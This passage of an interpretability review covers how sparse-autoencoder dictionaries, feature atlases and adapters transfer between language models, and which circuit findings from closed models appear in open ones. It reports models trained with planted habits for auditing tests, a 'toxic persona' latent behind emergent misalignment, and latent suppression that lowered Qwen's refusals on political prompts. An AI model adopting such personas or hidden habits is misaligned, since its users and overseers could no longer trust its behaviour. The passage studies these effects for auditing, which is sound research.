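Transferring a Gemma Scope SAE from the 2B model to the 9B model likewise raised FVU from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the reason is that activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model, so a dictionary transferred from the smaller model can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

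The carried dictionary is more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30–50% less computation than a dictionary trained from scratch, even counting the computation for the maps. This estimate assumes that the activations are already stored, so it leaves out the computation needed to run the models. For small dictionaries, the maps can take more computation than they save. The team repeated the experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma.

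Some kinds of latent transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium better than others. Chen and colleagues sorted the GPT-2 small latents by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different subject matter. They called a latent structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic if it fired on only some. A latent for the last comma in a list would be structural, for example, and one for food would be semantic. They then compared each latent's contribution to next-token predictions before and after the transfer. Structural latents mostly kept their role, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly, with fewer in between. The team suggests that larger models use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific concepts.

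Steering transferred just as unevenly. Directions that made one Gemma 2 model answer in a particular language worked in the other for only some languages, with better results for common ones. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. The concepts a safety auditor would look for are mostly semantic, so the average quality of a stitch gives little assurance that any one of them will transfer.

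### One dictionary for four model families

Chen and colleagues stitched only models from the same family, which share a tokenizer. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. A latent has the same number in every model but a separate direction in each. Training works as follows:

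1. All four models read the same text. Their tokenizers split it differently, so a program cuts the text into the shortest pieces that end at a token boundary in every model, and records each model's activation at the end of each piece.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which scores every latent in the shared dictionary.
3. The program scales the four sets of scores to the same overall size and adds them. The 128 latents with the highest totals become active for all four models, but each model keeps its own activation values.
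4. Half the time, one randomly chosen model picks the active latents by itself. This prepares the dictionary for use on a single model.
5. Each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation from its own code and also, after rescaling, from the codes of the other three.

The finished dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance on average when applied to each model alone, compared with 0.831 for SAEs trained separately for each model. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the same four models did much worse, mainly because of Gemma.

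| Variance explained | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 |

The four models also largely used the same latents. When 128 latents were selected independently for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. The typical correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.785, which was 1.8 times the figure for separately trained SAEs whose latents the team paired afterwards.

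Ognev and colleagues then froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and a decoder for each. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it later, the dictionary explained 97–98% as much variance as the model's own SAE. The figure was 97% for Qwen3.5 2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers. For the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B and for Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B, the dictionary did as well as the models' own SAEs.

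Labels were harder to share. Only about 11% of the label and model pairs met the team's standard for a clear label, although separate SAEs did no better, at 4–10%. Labels that were clear for one model remained fairly accurate for the others. Scores for how well a label described what a latent responds to correlated above 0.9 between models, while scores for how well it described the latent's effect on the output correlated at 0.37. A latent can therefore respond to much the same thing in two models but affect their next-token predictions differently.

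### Predicting one model from four others

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, ran a harder test. They trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on a panel of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, froze it, and attached a fifth model by fitting only a decoder. The encoder receives only the panel models' activations, so the frozen dictionary, which they call an atlas, has to predict the fifth model's activations from the panel's activations on the same text.

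They did this twice, leaving Mistral 7B out of the panel once and Qwen2.5 7B once. Each model was in the panel for the other's test, so the results can be compared.

| | FVU in the panel | FVU when left out | Added loss in the panel | Added loss when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Qwen fitted much worse than any panel model, but leaving it out raised FVU by 0.20, slightly less than the 0.24 for Mistral. The added loss differed much more, so the parts of Qwen that the atlas missed must matter far more to Qwen's predictions. Wu and Che attribute the gap to the panel, which for Qwen consisted of four models developed in the West.

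They also trained a second dictionary on whatever the atlas failed to predict, to find what is distinctive about a model. To test this, they trained copies of Mistral and Qwen to have odd habits, such as recommending an invented dessert brand. In all six runs, the latent that best separated affected answers from normal ones concerned the planted habit. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked only 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder.

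In the unmodified Qwen model, the second dictionary contained a group of latents about emergency powers, media suspensions and public order. Suppressing their direction lowered the refusal rate to 64% on political prompts that Qwen had always refused, and had no effect on questions about subjects such as mathematics and cooking. These latents distinguish Qwen from four particular models, but other models may have them too. A panel with another Chinese model might have predicted them.

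The poor fit for Qwen can be consistent with the good fit for new models in SharedSAE because the two methods give a new model different amounts of help. When Ognev and colleagues attached Gemma 3 1B to their dictionary with only a decoder, it reached 80% of its own SAE's score, compared with 98% when it also had an encoder. A good part of each model's activity is therefore hard to predict from other models, even when the same dictionary can describe it.

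### Universal adapters

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects models through a shared space of dense vectors instead of a shared dictionary. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all models share two small networks between these maps. The maps are trained to preserve each model's activations, translate them into other models' activations, and place the same text at nearly the same point whichever model processes it. A tool trained in the shared space then works on every connected model.

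The team first fitted a simple linear map between Llama 3.2 3B and each of nine candidate models, then tested whether they could use a translated activation to identify its matching text from 4,096 possibilities. This worked at least 98% of the time for four candidates, but less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. The team dropped those five, so its results cover only models already known to be compatible.

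An SAE trained in the shared space activated 32 latents per text. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 were the same. This was also true of pairs that included OLMo 2 7B, which was added after the space was frozen. Kim and colleagues report that this SAE retains 94–99% of the usefulness of separate SAEs, but that percentage again relies on the lenient comparison with zeroed activations. The shared SAE added 0.19 to 0.40 to the loss, two to six times as much as the separate SAEs did.

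Kim and colleagues also used the space to apply a tool built for one model to others. They translated activations from five models into those of Qwen2.5 7B and passed them to a published natural language autoencoder for that model. A classifier then used the resulting descriptions to identify which of nine kinds of text the original model had been processing. It was right 85–94% of the time, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5's own activations.

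Ten more models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, were added later. The largest, Qwen3 14B, had the worst reconstruction, with 59% of variance explained. Reconstruction quality appears to depend more on the number of dimensions in a model's vectors than on its parameter count. The shared space has 3,072 dimensions, and models whose vectors have more than that lost the most, while Falcon3 10B, whose vectors fit in the space, had 97% of variance explained. A wider shared space might remove much of the problem.

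### Agreement that training builds in

These results do not all support the same conclusion, because some of the agreement between models comes from how the maps and dictionaries were trained. The table separates what each method was trained to fit from the results that its training did not directly reward.

| Study | What the fitting makes agree | What it does not directly reward |
|---|---|---|
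| Kissane and colleagues | Nothing, but the two models share an origin | Reconstruction of the other model's activations |
| Chen and colleagues | Activations at one layer | Roles of individual latents; steering |
| Ognev and colleagues | Choice of latents and their activation values | Labels; effects on the output |
| Wu and Che | The new model's activations, as far as the panel can predict them | Detection of planted habits |
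| Kim and colleagues | Each text's position in the shared space | Probes for behaviour; use of another model's tools |

SharedSAE's training rewards selecting the same latents across models and giving them compatible values, and two of its three tests of agreement measure those same things. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the models they attached after freezing the dictionary. This only partly answers the objection, because a new model's encoder learns from the latents that the original models selected. Each latent in effect gets a linear probe that detects in the new model what the others responded to. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it or that a dictionary trained on that model alone would have found it.

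Matching separately trained dictionaries probably understates what models share, whereas joint training probably overstates it. If SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is 1.8 times the figure for separate SAEs, the separate figure is about 0.44. But changing the random seed alone can replace most of an SAE's latents, so a low correlation between two models is partly due to SAE training rather than to differences between the models.

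Effects on the output are better evidence, because SharedSAE's training doesn't reward them. Ognev and colleagues found that steering with the same latent moved all four models towards the same concept. Scores for how strongly each labelled latent affects the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. They also searched for 13 kinds of concept that earlier interpretability papers had reported. To pass, a latent had to respond to the concept in all four models, and its strongest examples in new text had to confirm the meaning. Most candidates failed, and six latents passed.

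Untrained networks would be another useful control. They also have latents for single words, so two random networks given the same text might share many of these latents. Running SharedSAE on such networks would show how much agreement comes from the text alone.

A failure to find shared features can also be misleading. Gemma 3 4B failed the linear screen for the universal adapter, and a crosscoder explained only 23% of the variance in Gemma 3 1B, yet SharedSAE explained 82%. One likely reason for the gap is that SharedSAE scales each model's scores before adding them, so a model with unusually large activations cannot dominate the choice of latents. The crosscoder result alone could easily have suggested that Gemma's features are unlike those of other models.

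### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis to explain why unrelated models might have similar representations. It holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, because all of them are learning about the same underlying world, whether from text or images. In support, Huh and colleagues reported that larger language and vision models increasingly match in which items they represent as similar. If the hypothesis is right, two strong models should have more in common than two weak ones, which would help findings transfer to flagships.

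How far the convergence goes is in dispute. Ognev and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues as a challenge. That paper re-examined convergence between different kinds of data at a larger scale. Ognev and colleagues treat the hypothesis as background and claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tested.

Another objection is that the agreement may come from the training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so they could converge on the regularities of that text without converging on anything deeper. This may not matter much for transfer between two language models, as long as their data is similar. It matters more for features that come from private data or later stages of training.

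Similarity between items is also a coarse measure. Two models can both represent a pair of news articles as more similar than an article and a recipe, yet differ on a feature that appears in one text out of a million, because such a feature hardly affects the average. The semantic latents that transferred badly in GPT-2 fit this concern. So does the suggestion from Chen and colleagues that larger models gain more specific concepts, since a large model would then have a small model's features and others besides. They think it unlikely that all good models share every feature, which is the strongest form of universality.

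Finally, models with similar representations may compute differently. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on Pythia by Zhang and Xin as evidence that geometric similarity does not guarantee that one network can use another's translated activations. Kim and colleagues had more success in their own test, in which they replaced the activation at the last token of a text with one translated from another model and let the receiving model finish the prediction. It predicted the same next token as it did without the replacement 72–88% of the time. However, the receiving model had processed all the earlier tokens itself, so it still had most of the information it needed.

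### What the maps require

All of these methods need activations from both models. Stitching and universal adapters fit their maps to pairs of activations on the same text, and SharedSAE and the atlas need a new model's activations to attach that model. Even applying a base SAE to a chat model without a map requires the chat model's activations. Wu and Che list this requirement as a limitation of their method. An outsider who can only prompt a closed model and read its answers cannot fit any of the maps.

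Kim and colleagues used activations from only 10,000 positions in ordinary, unlabelled text to attach OLMo 2 7B, and using ten times as many made almost no difference. A developer could therefore attempt this on its own flagship without much data.

Training examples are text, so one model's examples can be used to train another without mapping features between the two. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an SAE to find features missing from a training set and generate examples that contain them, much as the Qwen Team did for safety training. They report that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models share a feature space, which lets examples chosen with one model's SAE help train another.

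In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the largest model and compared models across the widest gap in size of any of these studies. They trained Gemma 3 27B to label a latent from its direction alone, then used affine maps to bring in directions from the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the 1B and 4B models. They measured how often the new labels agreed with existing ones on Neuronpedia. The table shows the results for latents sampled from the whole dictionary, using the less strict of two inclusion standards.

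| Source of the latents | Labelled by the same model | Labelled by the 27B model through a map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.0% | – |

Some meaning carries over between models that differ 27-fold in size, since the 27B model scored under 3% before it was trained for the task. But four out of five labels for the 1B model's latents still disagreed with the reference. Meng and colleagues also tested only labelling, not whether the mapped directions could rebuild the larger model's activations. In tests of reconstruction, the largest jump in size for an SAE carried directly from one model to another was from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, and the largest model attached to a shared space was Qwen3 14B. Outsiders with enough hardware could test a far wider gap without any developer's help, using much larger open models such as DeepSeek R1.

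## Which findings have been seen in both open and closed models?

A shared dictionary can show that two models contain similar information, but a finding also concerns how a model uses it. The best-documented comparisons between open and closed models cover six findings. Anthropic or OpenAI first reported most of these in closed models, and other researchers then looked for them in open ones.

| Finding | First reported in | Also examined in | Did the second test need a suite from the model's developer? | Result |
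|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop recall | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Used Gemma Scope for Gemma; no dictionary for Llama | Same intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3 up to 14B; 23 open models | No | Partial match, extent disputed |
| Addition by lookup table | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Several open models | No | Unsettled |
| Recognizing known names | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic used its own private dictionary | Similar role, wiring not compared |
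| Misaligned persona | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | No | Similar latents |
| Global workspace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B | No | Some tests succeeded, others failed |

These comparisons are all between closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI and open models from other developers, mainly Google, Meta and Alibaba.

### How an attribution graph is built

The circuit comparisons rely mostly on attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the open-source version. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

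1. The program runs the model and records which transcoder latents are active on each token in each layer. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", so the model's output stays the same.
2. It freezes the attention patterns and the normalization factors at their values for this prompt. The score of each latent, before its threshold, then becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier tokens, latents and error nodes.
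3. It takes the most likely next tokens, either the top ten or as many as cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. Working backwards from these, it computes the direct effect of every earlier node on each later one.
4. It removes the nodes and links that have little influence on the output.
5. A person reads the passages that activate each remaining latent, labels the latents, and groups those with similar meanings.
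6. The person checks the explanation by changing some latents and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, gives the strength of a link from a source s to a target t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a is the activation of the source. The weight w combines the source's decoder direction, the frozen path between the two layers, and the target's encoder direction.

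In an invented example, a latent promoting the word "Austin" has a score of 5.0. An earlier latent for Texas has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3.0 (60%). A latent for Dallas has an activation of 4.0 and a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 1.0 (20%) directly, bypassing Texas. The remaining 1.0 (20%) comes from error nodes and is unexplained.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information moved from one token to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. A graph also describes only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to the trace of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general. In many of their graphs, error nodes were so common that they hid the important steps.

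Comparisons with Claude are also harder because Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, while most open models have only single-layer ones. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong forum post, tests both kinds on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalty encouraged it to do so. The post also gives preliminary evidence that the two kinds sometimes suggest very different circuits in real language models. Graphs made with different kinds of transcoder can therefore differ even if the models work the same way.

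### Two-hop recall

A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorized association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both. The paper's graph for this prompt contains a group of latents for Texas, which combines with a group for "say a capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

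Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same intermediate step in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope transcoders. Latents for Texas came before latents for "say Austin". Other paths went straight from Dallas to Austin, as in Haiku. The difference between the two models' transcoders makes it hard to compare how much each model relies on this shortcut. If a cross-layer transcoder turns chains into single steps, it could make Haiku's shortcut look stronger than it is, but it would be less likely to produce a false Texas step.

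The Dallas prompt is well known, but a single prompt is weak evidence. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 100 similar questions, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. They had GPT-5 mini label and group the latents, which can take a person one to two hours per graph. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs. In two of the other three, the right latents were present but ungrouped, and in the third they were missing from the pruned graph.

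Setting each group's strength to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised the probability, including on questions the model originally got wrong. This confirms that Gemma uses the intermediate step, although turning a latent up or down is a less specific test than replacing Texas with California and getting Sacramento.

The result does not depend on transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the circuit in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B using only the model's own MLP neurons. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons had a large influence. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, and these fell into six groups:

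- capital
- state
- Dallas
- Texas
- "say a capital"
- "say Austin"

The groups match those in Haiku. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way the group's label suggested. For example, when the Texas group was suppressed, the answer was still a state capital, but not Austin. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

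The team chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew which groups Anthropic had found, so the close match is partly a result of that choice. The interventions are better evidence because they could have shown that the labels were wrong.

The best-supported of the six findings is that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. This holds for models from three companies, with three kinds of tool, and an intervention confirmed it each time. The finding is fairly coarse, though, because two models could both do this but look up the capital in quite different ways.

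### Planning a rhyme

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that latents for "rabbit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed these latents, the second line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The model therefore seemed to choose the rhyme before writing the line that led up to it.

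*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this claim into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes the word to appear. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen looked for both in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders from the circuit-tracer project, not from Alibaba.

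A larger Qwen model wrote 985 opening lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. To test for forward planning, the researchers suppressed the latents for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and added those for a different sound. The larger models tested then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fairly good result given how often they rhymed without interference.

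To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen compared the original second line with the one the model wrote under steering, removing the last word from each. If the model had planned backwards, the new line should have made the new rhyme more likely. But under steering, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. They conclude that even the 14B model rarely plans a whole line. It sometimes plans a short phrase, such as "in the night".

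In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion without using a dictionary. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they averaged the model's activations at the end of 85 first lines. They then subtracted one sound's average from another's to get a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

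Their test of backward planning was also different. They took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the first line. The model then had to finish the line with no sign that it belonged to a poem. All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

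The two groups may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, which could produce the new rhyme regardless of the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed that influence, but their standard was easier to meet because a model only had to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen also selected rhyme latents with a rule that they say missed many of them, whereas Maar and colleagues used an average over many lines, which does not require finding each latent. An incomplete search for latents in a dictionary can therefore make a finding seem not to transfer.

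Maar and colleagues found differences between the open models too. In Haiku, the planned rhyme is present at the line break after the first line. Steering at that position had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In the other open models, steering worked only at the last word of the line.

Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the plan into the second line. Copying only those heads' activations from a steered run reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect on four examples. Anthropic's graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they do not show how Haiku comes to attend back to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues note that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce the Haiku result, which rests on a few examples.

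### Addition

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path roughly estimates the answer while another computes its last digit, 5. The second path uses lookup-table latents, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. When the team asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools.

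Work on GPT-J, Pythia and Llama suggests that those models rotate numbers around a helix instead. The two accounts are hard to compare because transcoders can represent a rotation as a lookup table.

Automatic labelling doesn't show which account is right. When Patel and colleagues ran their program on arithmetic questions in Gemma 2 2B, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. A label such as "numbers" fits both. The program also ignored each latent's layer and token position, which a person would use to reconstruct the steps.

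Two methods can give different accounts of how the same model does arithmetic. An earlier study had described how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Goodfire repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder and found a collection of narrow rules. One latent fired only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Since methods can disagree about a single model, finding a helix in Llama and a lookup table in Haiku is weak evidence that the models differ.

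### Recognizing known names

This finding was first reported in an open model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them. Using the Gemma Scope SAEs, they found latents that fire on known names of all four kinds, and others that fire on unknown names.

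Amplifying an unknown-name latent made the chat model decline questions about people it could recognise, and amplifying a known-name latent made it invent facts about people it couldn't. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base model, so the chat model seems to reuse a distinction that existed before it learned to decline questions.

About four months later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described a related circuit in Haiku. Latents for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates known-name latents that suppress the "can't answer" latents, so the model answers. For an invented person, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" latents stay active and the model declines. When the team activated the known-answer latents for Batkin, Haiku wrote that he played chess.

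Both models have an internal signal for whether they recognize a name, and it controls whether they answer. Turning the signal on made each model give made-up facts about a person it didn't recognize. But Anthropic found the circuit with its own private dictionary and did not start from a Gemma latent, so this was an independent discovery rather than a test of a prediction.

The Gemma study provides less evidence about how the signal works. SAEs at separate layers can show that a latent matters, but not whether refusal is the default and knowledge switches it off, as in Haiku. The Gemma Scope transcoders cover only a base model, so they are poorly suited to studying refusal. Outsiders could instead look for the same mechanism with the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for the Gemma 3 chat models.

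### Misaligned personas

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on material such as insecure code and incorrect advice, then used an SAE to see which latents had become more active.

The latent with the largest effect, which the team called a "toxic persona" latent, responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models made their answers less misaligned.

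OpenAI did not release this SAE. In *Finding "Misaligned Persona" Features in Open-Weight Models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) looked for similar latents in the chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using SAEs that Arditi had trained. They too compared the models before and after training on bad advice, and found latents that could make the original models misaligned.

This finding transferred from a closed model to open ones without a suite from Alibaba or Meta. It might not have transferred, because the open models could have become misaligned without any single direction having much effect. However, a latent in Qwen that resembles OpenAI's may not represent the same thing. Outsiders can compare the latents' labels and steering effects, but they cannot run OpenAI's SAE on the texts that activate the Qwen latent.

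The finding may also be easy to transfer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspects that emergent misalignment has an obvious linear direction in most cases and is easy to detect. If so, taking the difference between average activations would probably find that direction as well as an SAE does, and a developer could look for it in a flagship without first training an SAE.

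Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss-20b would allow the same experiment on a model much more closely related to OpenAI's closed ones.

### The global workspace

Anthropic's most recent large claim of this kind is about concepts that a model represents but does not write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps a small set of these concepts available for many different tasks. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes selected information available to many specialized processes at once.

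The method does not use a trained dictionary. Instead, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts. The result for each layer is a matrix:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

To read an activation h, they apply this matrix and then the model's usual output steps:

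softmax(W × norm(Jh))

W converts the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Ranking these scores gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. This tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" ranks first in the J-lens list, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

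The average matters because an activation can affect the output differently in each context. If a small push in one direction changes the score for "spider" with a slope of 2 on one prompt and 0 on another, the average slope is 1. A direction that affects the output only in an unusual context therefore gets a low average.

To test the method, the team replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish. This suggests that the workspace affects deliberate answers more than automatic ones.

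Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an early draft from Anthropic and repeated many of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. Dehaene and colleagues include their results:

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated |
| Recognizing the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
| Associated concepts | Low scores, but counted as a success after inspection |
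| Keeping a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Reporting a swapped concept | Weak positive effect |
| Separate bands of layers | Similar but less distinct |
| Two-hop recall | Ambiguous |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the main claim replicated, namely that the model has a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. The table supports the claim for some tasks, but not for the kinds of multi-step reasoning that make it most interesting.

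The two-hop result shows how such a test can mislead. Swapping "France" for another country changed the capital that Qwen named, but swapping the answer, "Paris", always had a larger effect. The direction for Paris may be close to the direction for France plus a general direction for capitals, in which case swapping the country could have changed the answer directly. In Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the capital, as expected if the country came first. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to separate the two explanations.

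The failures on rhymes and arithmetic are also hard to interpret, and Nanda suggests that experimenter error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain them. Maar and colleagues found that Qwen3 models plan rhymes, including some with far fewer than 27 billion parameters. It would be surprising if Qwen 3.6 27B did not plan rhymes at all, so a problem with the J-lens test is a more likely explanation for the rhyming failure.

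The team also tried the lens on Qwen3.5 397B-A17B, a much larger open model. Fitting it on four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though the team did not check it closely. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Neuronpedia added lenses for ten more models, including some from the Gemma and gpt-oss families. Lenses have a big advantage over dictionaries because nobody has to wait for the developer to train a suite.

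Outsiders also made a new discovery with the lens on Qwen, which showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and the first lines of poems. Pushing against the directions for those tokens made the model less likely to identify a pun. Nanda's group suspects that other models have similar concepts but that the lens cannot show them, because their vocabularies have no single token with that meaning. The prediction extends to closed models, where only the developers can test it.

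*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, another LessWrong post, is one of two informal sources that suggest limits. It found that on one measure the J-lens did worse than an older, simpler method in all 11 layers tested. Refitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Too little data probably doesn't explain the failure, because Anthropic found in its own tests that ten prompts worked nearly as well as a thousand. GPT-2 may be too small and too old to have much of a workspace.

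In *J-space, open models*, Elie let an AI system run most of the experiments on several open models. The system scored how similarly different models arrange their J-lens directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models typically scored 0.5–0.7 at the same relative depth, while two separate fits on one model scored about 0.997. Elie warns that someone more expert might find flaws in the design. If the figures are right, the models arrange these concepts in partly similar ways, but not similarly enough for one model's lens to work on another.

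### Circuits across scale

Before anyone had published a suite, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether circuit analysis works on larger models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), they applied methods from small models to Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters. They found a small set of attention heads that promote the letter of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions.

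The methods worked, but the explanation was incomplete. The heads seemed to use an answer's position in the list, such as "third item". This described their behaviour well for ordinary questions, but only partly when the team replaced the usual letters with random ones. The study clearly shows that the methods can transfer to a large closed model. It is weaker evidence that findings transfer, because the team did not look for a circuit already found in a smaller model.

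In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for simple tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, in open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same algorithms tended to appear in small and large models, at about the same point in training. The attention heads that carried out a step could change during training even when the algorithm did not. Findings about an algorithm may therefore transfer between model sizes even when findings about particular components do not.

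Hanna and Ameisen extended this work to models with up to 14 billion parameters, in what they describe as the largest study of its kind on open models. Besides rhymes, they tested sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". A model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected the noun.

- The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a".
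- The 4B and 8B models did better as size increased, but often failed.
- The 14B model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

In the 14B model, latents for "accountant" fed into latents for "say an". The 4B and 8B models had such latents too, but far fewer of them were active when the models got the answer wrong. Multiplying these latents' activations by five greatly improved the results. The mid-sized models therefore had an early form of the circuit, while the smallest models rarely had any of it.

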